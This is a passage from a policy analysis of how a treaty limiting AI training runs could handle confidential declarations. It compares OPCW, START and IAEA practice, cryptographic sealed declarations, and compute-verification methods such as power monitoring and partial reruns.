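The OPCW policy reconciles sharing declarations among member states with the need-to-know rule by treating every member state as having an "unquestionable need to know" whether the others comply. The declaring state can classify its declaration, but the OPCW can still send it to other members. The policy also bars states from using confidentiality to conceal a violation.

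States that receive declarations must protect the information at least as well as their own information of comparable classification, and may use it only in connection with their rights and obligations under the Convention. If the OPCW asks, they must explain how they handle the material and name the people who have received it. These duties also apply to rival states, but the annex doesn't prevent rivals from receiving the declarations.

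In a supplement to its handbook on declarations, the OPCW (2008) told states not to send classified papers by email, post, courier or ordinary fax. An accredited diplomat brought them to a room at headquarters in The Hague, where two staff members checked the diplomat's identity card and signed a receipt. When another state had a confidential document to collect, the OPCW notified it by fax and, if the title was confidential, wrote only that "a document" was ready. These precautions would protect the ministry's declaration from outsiders while it was on its way to the rival's embassy.

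### Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected

The OPCW has three classification levels, based on the harm that unauthorised disclosure would do to the Convention, a state, a company or an individual:

- **Restricted** covers information whose disclosure would be prejudicial to their interests, such as routine confidential letters and general reports on verification.
- **Protected** covers information whose disclosure may cause substantial damage. Examples are inspection reports, the OPCW's plans for future inspections, and unpublished information about how a plant makes its products.
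- **Highly Protected** covers information whose disclosure would cause serious damage, including to national security. Examples are chemical samples and the results of their analysis, site plans, detailed process data, and lists of a company's customers with the quantities they bought.

The policy lists declarations as an example at all three levels, and the declaring state chooses the level, which determines how carefully people must handle the document. Staff number each copy of a Highly Protected file, and they can make one only with a senior staff member's approval or under a standing order. But at every level, the OPCW must send material covered by paragraph 2(b) to the other members. A Highly Protected declaration can therefore go to as many governments as a Restricted one, whereas in a national system a higher classification usually means fewer readers.

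Unless the state sets an end date, the classification lasts indefinitely. The OPCW needs the state's written consent to lower or remove it. Staff who use a classified declaration in their own report must normally classify the report at least as highly.

Publishing information requires a separate decision. The policy uses the word "release" only for disclosure beyond the organisation and its members' governments, so sending a declaration to a rival member is not release. The Director-General can publish general information that isn't about any particular state, facts about the organisation, and unclassified information that a state has agreed to make public. The organisation can release confidential information if the state it concerns consents. The Director-General must ask the state for written consent, and the state may not withhold it to escape its obligations. Without consent, the Executive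 Council or the conference of all members must decide, for example when they refer a case to the UN Security Council.

### When someone leaks

The OPCW defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure of its information, even if it was accidental or harmless. Staff can also violate the rules without leaking anything, if they handle a document so carelessly that they create a clear risk of a leak.

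Suppose an AI treaty body adopted the same procedure, and one of its reviewers sold the ministry's training code to a company. If the ministry's government alleged a breach, the Director-General would have to investigate, first judging whether the allegation came with enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to find a violation. If it did, the Director-General would notify the Executive Council, and could suspend the reviewer or remove her access to files. An investigation lasting more than three months would normally require a progress report. The final report would come in two versions, a full one for those directly involved and one with the secrets removed for any member that requested it. The OPCW opened an investigation of this kind after documents from its inquiry into an attack in Douma, Syria, became public.

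The Director-General can discipline current staff under the staff rules. Former staff face a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or the loss of financial entitlements such as those from its provident fund. These penalties are a weak deterrent for an AI specialist whose next employer might pay her several times as much. In a serious case, the Director-General can also waive the person's immunity from prosecution. The OPCW has no criminal court, so a member state would have to prosecute, and it might be unable to do so if the thief had moved to a country outside the treaty.

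The ministry could not recover its losses from the organisation, because paragraph 22 of the annex provides that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches committed by its staff. A treaty body with a modest budget could hardly insure the military secrets of all its members, and if it had to pay for leaks, it might be reluctant to admit them. But under this rule, the state that hands over the information bears nearly all the loss if the organisation's security fails.

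If a government leaks another state's declaration, the OPCW can do less. The suspected state must help the Director-General "to the extent possible" and take appropriate legal action at home. The Director-General can raise the matter with the Executive Council, on which the suspected state may have a seat.

### The Confidentiality Commission

States can take unresolved disputes to the Confidentiality Commission, whose 20 members serve in a personal capacity. The OPCW policy gives four seats to each of five world regions. The Commission hears disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. It can also hear a case between two states if both choose to bring it there, and other confidentiality disputes that the conference of members refers to it.

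The Commission first seeks a settlement, normally through a mediation committee with one member from each region. If mediation fails, the Commission writes a report with nonbinding recommendations. It can issue a binding decision in a dispute between two states, but only if both have agreed to that. The policy provides no route to a binding decision for a state whose dispute is with the OPCW itself.

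The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission held its first meeting in The Hague in September 1997 (OPCW, *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission*, 1997). As of May 2016, nobody had called on it to resolve a dispute (OPCW, 2016). Its members rehearse every year, and in May 2024 they prepared to practise conciliation and arbitration on a mock case (OPCW, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2024).

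The lack of cases up to 2016 may mean that states had few serious complaints, or that a government that has lost a secret prefers not to confirm the loss before 20 foreigners, especially when the most it can expect is a recommendation. An AI treaty that borrowed the procedure would be relying on one that no state had used in a real dispute in two decades of the CWC, let alone in a dispute between two major powers over military information.

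### What Washington and Moscow exchanged

The START treaties are closer to what the United States and China would need, because each side gave information directly to its main adversary. Under START I, the parties declared their strategic missiles, launchers and bombers and regularly updated the data. They exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a separate classified agreement, which kept them from the public and other governments, and undertook not to publish them unless both agreed.

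Scher and colleagues note that each side also handed over nearly all the telemetry from its missile tests. Telemetry is the measurements a missile transmits in flight, which help the other side check the missile's declared performance. The parties also had to supply any playback equipment and formatting information needed to read it. A comparable rule for AI would require states to share the logs of a training run and the software that displays them.

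The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Greco explains that inspectors under the treaty could disclose information from their inspections only with the permission of the government that had sent them. The state receiving the information therefore controlled disclosure, which is the reverse of originator control. Greco also describes the Vienna Document of 1990, a politically but not legally binding agreement under which a much larger group of European and North American states gave one another details of their military structure, budgets and plans for major weapons.

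These exchanges show that rivals will trade military secrets when both expect to gain, but also that one side may stop if the other does. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of the START treaties, in February 2023, it did not send its next regular data update, and the United States withheld its own.

A military training run is a harder case than a missile force, though. American satellites could already see Soviet missile silos, so declaring their coordinates gave away less than declaring the location of a 512-chip cluster, which no satellite can identify. A country that declared its silos still had submarines at sea, whose positions it did not report, while the ministry might have only one cluster. Telemetry revealed how a missile performed, but it did not give the other side a working missile.

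### The sharing clauses in the MIRI draft

Two clauses in the draft by Scher and colleagues require information to be shared with the United States and China. Article IV.2(f) requires the treaty body to maintain robust security practices and, in the next sentence, to share information about declared training runs with both governments. Article X.4 imposes a wider duty to pass on everything unfiltered, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results.

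Under the draft, only the two members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, have a general right to read declarations. The Council can invite selected states to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they need to take part. France would therefore declare its military training runs to both China and the United States, but would see a Chinese declaration only if China agreed. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is more even-handed, since every member receives declarations.

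The wide scope of Article X.4 creates problems for other parts of the draft. Scher and colleagues want other governments to give the treaty body intelligence about violations, and they require the body to protect state secrets. But if Japan submitted images of a hidden Chinese data centre, Article X.4 would require the treaty body to pass them to China. China could work out from the images what Japan's satellites can see, so Japan would do better to send them privately to the US government.

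Whistleblowers face a similar risk. The draft requires the treaty body to protect their identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. But if a Chinese engineer reported an undeclared cluster, the treaty body would have to pass her report to China. A lawyer could argue that the specific duty to protect her name overrides the general duty to share, but even without her name, a report that only five people could have written would put her in danger. The draft needs an explicit exception for whistleblower reports and for intelligence from other states.

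It is less clear what happens to the training data, because staff see it only under supervision and with protections against copying. If they never take a copy, the treaty body can pass on only their notes and conclusions. But the treaty body can obtain checkpoints, including the final trained model. Read literally, Article X.4 then entitles the ministry's rival to a copy of that model.

Seeing the other's declaration also doesn't guarantee that either power can act on what it finds. A challenge inspection, in which one state requests the inspection of a suspected site in another, requires consensus in the Executive Council. The council has only two members, so each can block an inspection of its own sites. American analysts might conclude from a Chinese declaration that a run had broken the limit and still be unable to have the site inspected.

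### Grading the ministry's file

If the ministry classified its declaration by the OPCW's criteria, the result might look like this:

| Field | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP estimate | Restricted | Gives the scale of the run but not the model's size |
| Dates of the run | Protected | Tell a hacker when to attempt an intrusion |
| Number, type and connections of chips | Protected | Comparable to technical information about a chemical plant |
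| Serial numbers | Highly Protected | Could expose suppliers, much as a customer list exposes buyers |
| Location | Highly Protected | Could allow an attack on a site unknown to rivals |
| Training code | Highly Protected | Comparable to detailed process data |
| Training data | Highly Protected | Could expose intelligence sources |
| Checkpoints | Highly Protected | Comparable to samples, because the recipient can run its own tests |

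Some of these levels depend on circumstances. The location of a data centre that already appears on public maps might need only a Restricted marking, and the dates become less sensitive once the run is over. The ministry would make the final decision, and might prefer to mark the whole file Highly Protected.

The three levels don't separate the most dangerous fields from the merely serious ones. Highly Protected begins at "serious damage", the wording that defines Secret in the United States, and the OPCW system has no equivalent of Top Secret or of US compartments. A recipient that protected the ministry's training data like its own Secret documents could therefore argue that it had met its obligations, even if the ministry had allowed only a few dozen of its own people to see that data.

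Under the CWC, much of the Highly Protected material never appears in a declaration. Inspectors see process diagrams and detailed operating data during a visit, and the plant can often keep the papers on site. Other governments receive the declarations, which mainly contain quantities, locations and descriptions of activities. Under the MIRI draft, the report itself would include the code and the data. A treaty that combined the OPCW's circulation rule with the draft's list of contents would give other governments much more sensitive information than the OPCW does.

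### Giving secrets to the adversary

States classify military information mainly to keep it from their adversaries, and under this view the treaty body would send those adversaries the information. The classification levels and the breach procedure would not solve this problem, because they are aimed at people who pass information to unauthorised readers, and the rival's analysts would be authorised. The CWC limits what recipients may do with a declaration, but no one outside the rival's government could tell whether an analyst who had checked the ministry's coordinates also gave them to a colleague planning air strikes. The MIRI draft adds to this risk by making American and Chinese verification rely on the two countries' intelligence services.

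Reciprocity provides some protection. If China used American declarations to attack American computer systems, the United States could stop sending them, but it would first have to find out where the attackers got their information. The threat would also have no effect on a country like France, which would receive no declarations to lose. Even with equal access, the power with better training methods or better-placed informants would reveal more, so whichever government believed itself ahead would have more reason to refuse the exchange.

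A supporter of sharing could reply that the loss of secrets is partly intended. If a rival receives every model a ministry trains, training one brings no lasting advantage, and both sides have less reason to race. That argument works best if neither side can hide its runs. Otherwise, the ministry might move its most valuable work to an undeclared cluster, or train a smaller model with less than 10^22 FLOP, which it doesn't have to report. Passing on checkpoints would also give every newly trained military model to two more governments, or one more if the ministry were American or Chinese, even though the treaty is meant to limit dangerous AI.

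The CWC avoided some of this difficulty because its members had promised to destroy the weapons they declared. India finished destroying its stockpile in 2009, after which a rival could do little with the old inventory. The ministry, by contrast, would declare a model it intended to use, perhaps for years.

The objection is therefore strongest against sharing the training data and the checkpoints. Leaking these fields would do the most damage, and a rival's own intelligence would seldom help it check them. An informant at a shipping company can report shipments of chips, and a satellite can show that a large building is drawing power. A rival can compare those observations with the declared number of chips, dates and FLOP estimate, which are less sensitive and closer to what Washington and Moscow exchanged.

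Location is the hardest field to decide on. A rival needs the coordinates to point its satellites at the site, and would need the same coordinates to destroy it.

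## Third view: the secrets stay with the declaring state

The defence ministry could avoid handing over its coordinates, or any other secret, by keeping the file itself. Inspectors would read it on the ministry's premises, and the treaty body would keep little more than their conclusions. The treaty body might also keep a short code, computed from the file, that would let it detect later changes without revealing the contents.

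The case for this view is that an organisation can't leak what it never holds. A hacker who broke into the treaty body's network would find no training code, and a dismissed employee would have no documents to sell. Under the CWC, a state bears nearly all the loss if the OPCW's security fails, yet has little control over that security. If the declaring state kept its own files, it would control the security that protects them.

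Secrecy law is still an obstacle, but a smaller one. A government that shows a document to a foreign inspector has disclosed it, even if she takes no copy, so the rules on release and on allies' consent still apply. But officials may find it easier to approve an hour of supervised reading than to send the document permanently to an office abroad.

Under this arrangement, the treaty body would lose its central archive. IAEA analysts can compare a country's reports with satellite images and earlier reports because all of this material is kept in Vienna. Inspectors who had to read each country's files in that country could easily miss that two ministries had listed the same chips. A workable version would probably still need a central register of chips, while the more sensitive material stayed with the declaring state.

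### Documents under lock and key

Treaties already leave some papers with the state. Under paragraph 2(e) of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one facility may stay "under lock and key at this facility". Inspectors must take away as little confidential information as they can, and they may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. Their report contains only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the secretariat puts these facts into a less sensitive form before anyone outside the organisation and the inspected state sees them.

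Nuclear safeguards have a similar rule for design information, which describes a plant's layout and equipment. Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the standard agreement in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), lets a state ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive designs on the state's premises. The state need not send them to Vienna, but it must keep them available for "ready further examination". The premises don't have to be the plant itself. Under a similar rule, the ministry could show its training code in an office in the capital without revealing where its computers are, though someone would still have to visit the computers to count the chips.

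A state can also ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Inspectors normally stay out of this area, which Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat call a "black box", during routine inspections. They can still account for the nuclear material that enters and leaves without seeing the process inside.

A server room would make a poor black box of this kind. Inspectors can account for uranium because whatever goes in must either come out or still be there, but they can't account for computation this way. The ministry's model takes up 40 gigabytes whether it has trained on 4.2 trillion tokens or 8.4 trillion, so inspectors who measured only what left the room would miss the illegal run. They would have to measure what went in, mostly electricity, and for how long.

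### Managed access

Managed access is inspection in which the host may shroud or remove sensitive items, or limit inspectors' view of them, but must still show compliance. Under the CWC's rules for challenge inspections, for example, the host may clear sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

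These measures suit chemical inspections because an instrument can test a sample for nerve agent without reporting what else is in it. In a data centre, most of the evidence is on the computers that the host would want to log off. An AI treaty would need a program or device that could similarly check one fact about a training run without revealing anything else.

The Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements lets a state use managed access to stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets (model text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Military secrecy in general isn't one of these purposes, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to add it.

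Under Article 7 of the protocol, managed access arrangements also may not stop the IAEA from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can name in its declaration the places where it may want managed access. With a similar clause, the ministry and the treaty body could agree before any inspector arrived on which racks the ministry would cover.

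Access under the protocol also depends on the type of location. Inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site. At certain other locations, such as a laboratory that does enrichment research without nuclear material, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means without delay. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. That much notice would give the ministry time to lock away its intelligence reports, but also to rewrite its training logs.

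### The MIRI draft's rules for sensitive sites

The draft by Scher and colleagues already contains much of this view. Its rules on reading files at the training facility, and on leaving with no data or storage devices, work like the OPCW's lock and key. The draft also requires written consent from American and Chinese inspectors. An American inspector can read a Chinese ministry's file in China, form her own judgement and go home without a copy. The US government then has a judgement from someone it trusts, which a neutral custodian could not offer, though France still has to rely on the treaty body.

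She will still remember some of what she read. She can't memorise 4.2 trillion tokens, but she can easily remember a location, a chip count, or the fact that the data included messages from a certain embassy. The main argument for this view therefore holds for documents and computer files, but much less well for short facts.

Article VII.5 allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive facilities, and provides for stricter security when foreign inspectors do enter. The automated methods described elsewhere in Article VII include tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms built into the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if states see them as unfair. A country whose computing is nearly all civilian would have to open most of its data centres fully, while a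 military power could keep inspectors at a distance from many of its own.

Article VII of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also varies verification by sensitivity, but it doesn't mention reduced physical access. It provides for the treaty body to rerun declared computations at its own facility, so the ministry would have to send its code and data there. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the treaty body only coordinates the reruns, so they could take place in the ministry's own country.

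Neither draft fully follows this view, since both let the treaty body request checkpoints. The ministry could keep every intercepted message to itself and still have to hand over a finished model trained on them. A stricter version would have the treaty body's staff test the checkpoints at the site.

### Sealing a declaration

With on-site reading, the ministry could change its file between the training run and the visit. A commitment, which is a short cryptographic value that fixes the content of a sealed document without revealing it, would make such a change detectable.

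The usual tool is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and a small change to the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover a random-looking input from its hash, or find two inputs with the same hash.

Suppose the ministry wants to seal its FLOP figure, 5.0 × 10^23. Before the run, it sends the treaty body a hash of the figure, and the treaty body passes the hash to every member so that nobody can quietly replace it. When inspectors ask the ministry to open the seal six months later, it tells them the figure, and they hash it and compare the result with the original. If the ministry claims 4.0 × 10^23 instead, the hashes won't match.

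In this form, the seal does not keep the figure secret. A figure between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, rounded to two significant digits, can take only 180 values, 90 for each power of ten. A rival can hash all 180 on a laptop in well under a second and see which one matches.

The remedy is to add a secret random number of 256 bits, *r*, before hashing:

*C* = *H*(*r*, 5.0 × 10^23)

Here *H* is the hash function and *C* is the commitment. The rival now has to guess *r* as well, so there are 180 × 2^256 combinations, or about 2 × 10^79. All the world's Bitcoin miners compute very roughly 10^21 hashes a second, and at that rate trying every combination would take more than 10^50 years. To open the seal, the ministry reveals *r* and the figure, and the inspectors repeat the calculation.

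The ministry can't use the random number to cheat later. To open the same commitment as either 5.0 × 10^23 or 4.0 × 10^23, it would need to find two different inputs with the same hash before sending the commitment. For a 256-bit hash function with no known weakness, this would take about 2^128 attempts, or some ten billion years for the same Bitcoin miners.

Each field needs its own random number. If the ministry used one number for the whole file, disclosing the dates of the run would also reveal that number, and a rival could go back to trying 180 FLOP figures. The hash of 17 terabytes of training data is as short as the hash of a date, so the ministry could commit to its entire data set in advance without any of the data leaving the building.

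### An escrow for a whole country

Arms control researchers first designed sealed declarations for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) addressed most states' reluctance to declare how many warheads they have. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) extended the idea to North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear and missile sites at the start of disarmament talks, but North Korea feared the list would be used to choose targets if the talks failed.

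Under their scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once and reveal it site by site. A single hash of the list would not allow this, because checking it would require the full text. Philippe and colleagues use a Merkle tree instead, which combines many small commitments into one:

1. They lay a grid over the map of North Korea, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart (roughly a mile). This gives 7 × 6 × 60², or 151,200, points.
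2. Each point gets a "leaf" of the tree. The leaf holds a commitment to the details of the site there, or to the fact that there is no site.
3. The leaves are combined in pairs, with one hash for each pair, then one for each pair of those hashes, and so on for 18 levels. The single hash at the top is the only thing that North Korea publishes.
4. To open one site, North Korea reveals that leaf's contents and the 18 neighbouring hashes on the path to the top. Inspectors recompute the path and check that it ends in the published value.

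The 18 hashes take up only 576 bytes at 256 bits each and reveal nothing about other sites. Only 100 to 200 of the leaves would describe real sites, but outsiders could not tell which.

Each leaf can also have several layers. In one example, the outer layer gives a storage site's type, coordinates and status, and contains a further commitment to the number of warheads and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer first and the inner one shortly before an inspection. The ministry could likewise put its dates in the outer layer and its training code in the inner one.

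The inspectors contribute a random number to each commitment, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number. States could make new commitments at regular intervals, signing each one together with a hash of the previous one. That would suit the MIRI draft's chip register, which states must update at least every 90 days. A state that later altered its figures for March would contradict every update it had signed since.

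Philippe and colleagues also consider the danger that someone finds a weakness in the hash function. Researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. As a precaution, each side can propose a function it trusts, and a suitable combination stays secure as long as either function does. China could choose its national standard, SM3, and the United States could choose SHA-3.

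The scheme can also help find omissions. If American intelligence detected banned activity at an undisclosed place, the United States would name the coordinates, and North Korea would prove whether the corresponding leaf contained a site. If the leaf did contain one, inspectors could visit later as planned; otherwise, a special inspection would follow.

With AI, a rival might abuse that right to ask. Every truthful "yes" confirms the location of a site, so a rival that could ask about thousands of points would soon have the map that the tree was meant to hide. A treaty would have to limit the number of questions or require some evidence for each. The limit would matter most to a ministry with a 512-chip cluster that no satellite can identify. Nobody knows how well the arrangement would work between hostile governments, since the talks with North Korea broke down in 2019 without producing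 such a declaration.

### Checking a run without reading it

Inspectors who open a sealed file learn what the ministry claimed before the run. To check whether the claim was true without reading the intelligence reports, they need separate evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six approaches that could each provide it. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three technical approaches are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power use.

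The ministry could do this with a power meter. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 512 of them running for 23 days use about 200 megawatt-hours, and a run of 46 days would use about 400. If the chips did nothing else, the meter reading would be enough to tell the legal run from the illegal one without revealing anything about the training data. But the ministry could say that it had spent the second 23 days running finished models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, points out that such devices cannot show what computation the chips were performing.

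Baker and colleagues would therefore combine sensors with partial reruns on a small, physically secure cluster that both sides trust. Suppose the ministry saved and sealed a checkpoint every 2.4 hours, which would divide its 23-day run into 230 segments. Inspectors would pick five at random. For each, the secure cluster would load the checkpoint from the start of the segment, repeat the training on the sealed data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Inspectors would learn only whether the two matched. Rerunning all five segments would take half a day on 512 H100s, or 16 days on 16 H100s.

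A ministry that had trained for 46 days might present the second half as the whole run and invent a single segment to connect the random starting parameters to its half-trained model. Inspectors who replayed five of the 230 segments at random would miss the invented one about 98 per cent of the time. They could always replay the segment in which the parameters changed most, but the ministry might then prepare data to make the jump look genuine. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such replays as an open research problem. The power meter helps because the ministry would still have to explain the other 200 megawatt-hours.

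Confidential computing, a feature of the most recent chips, is another option. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, it lets two parties agree on a program that both have inspected, give it private inputs, and learn nothing except the result. The ministry might feed in its training logs, and the program would report only that the total was below 10^24 FLOP. The board warns that a state using all its capabilities could probably defeat this protection. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. These would be harder for a state to break into secretly, but the ministry would have to bring its secrets to a building it did not fully control.

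Both the ministry and the inspectors have to trust each of these devices. The ministry will fear that a meter supplied by the inspectors contains a transmitter, and the inspectors will fear that one supplied by the ministry reports false readings. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the network devices.

### How much of this is ready in 2026

| Method | What inspectors learn | State of development |
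|---|---|---|
| Supervised reading on site | The file's contents | In use for nuclear and chemical inspections |
| Sealed declaration | Whether the file has changed | Standard hash functions exist, but a treaty would need agreed formats and procedures |
| Power and bandwidth monitors | How hard and how long the chips worked | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but secure versions need more work |
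| Partial reruns | Whether sampled segments are genuine | Deliberate deception is still an unsolved problem |
| Confidential computing | The output of an agreed program | Available in recent chips, but not safe against every state |
| Verification built into new chips | Potentially any chosen fact about a computation | Experts disagree on whether it is feasible between states |

In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the technical approaches could probably be circumvented until research made substantial progress. They described many of the technologies as "yet to be built or stress-tested". The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for verification hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", so even the optimists would not have expected production at scale before 2027. Later in 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant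 progress on secure chip mechanisms and thought two to five more years was the most relevant estimate.

A moratorium that began in 2026 would have to rely mainly on inspectors, locked rooms, cameras and sealed declarations. The IAEA has long experience with some of this equipment. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

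Small military runs may also have to wait longer for the newer tools. Baker and colleagues consider runs that use thousands of chips over several months, whereas the ministry needs 512 chips for 23 days. Its run would leave a smaller physical trace, and a secure cluster would be expensive for a run that small.

### If the sealed statement is false

A ministry can train on 8.4 trillion tokens and seal a declaration of 4.2 trillion with a hash. When it later reveals the declaration, the hash will match, because the hash shows only that the declaration hasn't changed since it was sealed. Sealing the training data as well wouldn't solve this, since the ministry could have trained on the same 4.2 trillion tokens twice.

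Sealing forces the ministry to commit to a figure before it knows what others have found out. Suppose it seals a figure of 512 chips, and a rival later produces a power contract suited to 1,024. The ministry then has to explain the difference, whereas without the seal it could have produced a file that appeared to have said 1,024 all along. Clerks can also make honest mistakes, so a treaty should let states submit dated corrections while keeping the original commitment.

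How well this deters lying depends on how often inspectors open sealed declarations and who chooses which ones. If a state makes 20 declarations a year, one of them false, and inspectors fully check five at random, they have a one in four chance of examining the false one. If this is repeated every year, they have a 68 per cent chance of examining at least one false declaration within four years. Philippe and colleagues note that a declaring state may prefer to choose the order itself, starting with sites already known or less sensitive. It could then leave the false declaration until last.

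If the ministry never declares a run, inspectors have no sealed file to open and would need other evidence to find the run. The same would be true if the treaty body held the files.

### If the file disappears

The treaty body can't reconstruct 17 terabytes of data from a 32-byte hash. If the ministry deletes the file or refuses to open it, the hash proves only that something once existed. This is the most serious weakness of leaving secrets with the state, and a custodian with its own copy would not have it.

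Some losses will be genuine, because fires and hackers can destroy records. Keeping two copies at separate sites, in cabinets sealed by inspectors, would make an accident a less believable excuse. The ministry could still break the seals, but doing so would leave evidence. The treaty body could also store an encrypted copy while the ministry kept the key. That copy would survive a fire at the ministry's sites, but the ministry could still refuse to decrypt it. Dividing the key among several governments would prevent any one state from blocking access, but enough of them acting together could open the file without the ministry's consent.

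The better remedy is to penalize a state for a missing file. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other parties may presume the refusal conceals a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The penalty has to be at least as heavy as the one for an illegal run. Otherwise a ministry that had broken the limit would be better off destroying the evidence and admitting to poor record-keeping.

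Under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can call on a state to take an essential and urgent step without delay, even if dispute settlement is already under way. An AI treaty would need a similar power because secrecy has led to disputes over access to sites and records.

The MIRI draft goes further by making use of the chips conditional on access. If at any time the treaty body's methods can't provide sufficient assurance about the chips, the state must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. The ministry could still keep a model it had finished before the dispute began, but it would lose the use of its 512 chips until it satisfied the inspectors.

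## Fourth view: classified runs are left out of the declarations

A ministry that keeps its own file still has to tell the treaty body that the file exists. Some defence and intelligence officials would probably refuse to disclose even that. They would want the treaty to cover civilian training runs and leave out classified ones, either completely or except for a few national totals.

### Programmes that officially do not exist

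Governments sometimes keep even the existence of a programme secret. The United States founded the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, in 1961 and did not acknowledge it until 1992. American law still provides for unacknowledged military programmes, and the Secretary of Defense can restrict reports on the most sensitive ones to the senior members of a few congressional committees. Officials who tell only a handful of their own legislators about a programme are unlikely to declare it to inspectors from dozens of countries.

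A sealed declaration would not satisfy supporters of this view. If a country that has never declared a military run submits a sealed file, its rivals learn that a project has begun and can start looking for it. A state that declined to answer only when it had something to hide would expose itself in the same way. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that certain records exist, which works only if they give the same reply when there are no records. An exclusion for secret runs would likewise have to be a standing right that a state could use without telling anyone.

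Officials can also argue that a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and that senators will listen if the heads of the intelligence agencies testify that it would expose their most secret work. History only partly supports this argument. In 2004 the Senate approved an Additional Protocol to the American nuclear safeguards agreement that contained a national security exclusion. But in 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no such exclusion, by 74 votes to 26. However, the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, whereas its armed forces intend to keep training AI models.

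### What paragraph 14 requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits most of its members from making nuclear weapons, but not from using nuclear energy for other military purposes, such as submarine reactors. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore covers material in peaceful activities. Its paragraph 14, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), explains how a state can take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use.

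The state must first inform the IAEA of the activity. It must also make clear that the use does not break any earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the IAEA is entitled to know the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country, and any exports of it.

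The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only procedure, timing and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA would therefore know how much uranium the navy had, but not how the reactor used it.

Under a similar clause, the defence ministry would tell the treaty body that it was doing classified training, promise to stay below 10^24 FLOP, and report a total. It would not have to show its code, its data or the purpose of the model. This would suit a programme that the government admits to having, but not one like the early National Reconnaissance Office, because the ministry would first have to tell an international organisation about the activity.

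### Two American exceptions

The US Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, goes further. Article 1(b) excludes any application that would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, or to locations or information associated with them. The United States decides which activities qualify, and the article does not require it to announce each omission, so an intelligence agency with an unacknowledged programme would want a similar clause.

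Other states lost little by accepting this clause, because the United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA is not trying to establish that it has no weapons programme. Verification under a moratorium would have to establish that no American run exceeded the limit. Military runs would be among those that worried other governments most, so the same clause would exclude much of what the treaty was supposed to check.

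Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in 1998, lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. American plants must still submit their declarations, and the OPCW would know which site it had been barred from inspecting. The Convention contains no such right and allows no reservations to its articles, so a refusal that was legal under American law could still violate the treaty. No president is publicly known to have used the power.

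If the ministry's government had a law like section 307, the ministry would declare its run as usual and the head of government could turn the inspectors away. Rivals would at least know that the site held something the government would risk a diplomatic dispute to protect.

### Submarine fuel

More than fifty years after the IAEA adopted paragraph 14, no country has concluded an arrangement under it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. Canada planned a nuclear submarine fleet in the 1980s but cancelled it in 1989. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are now in talks with the IAEA. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, estimates that the three programmes involve several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade.

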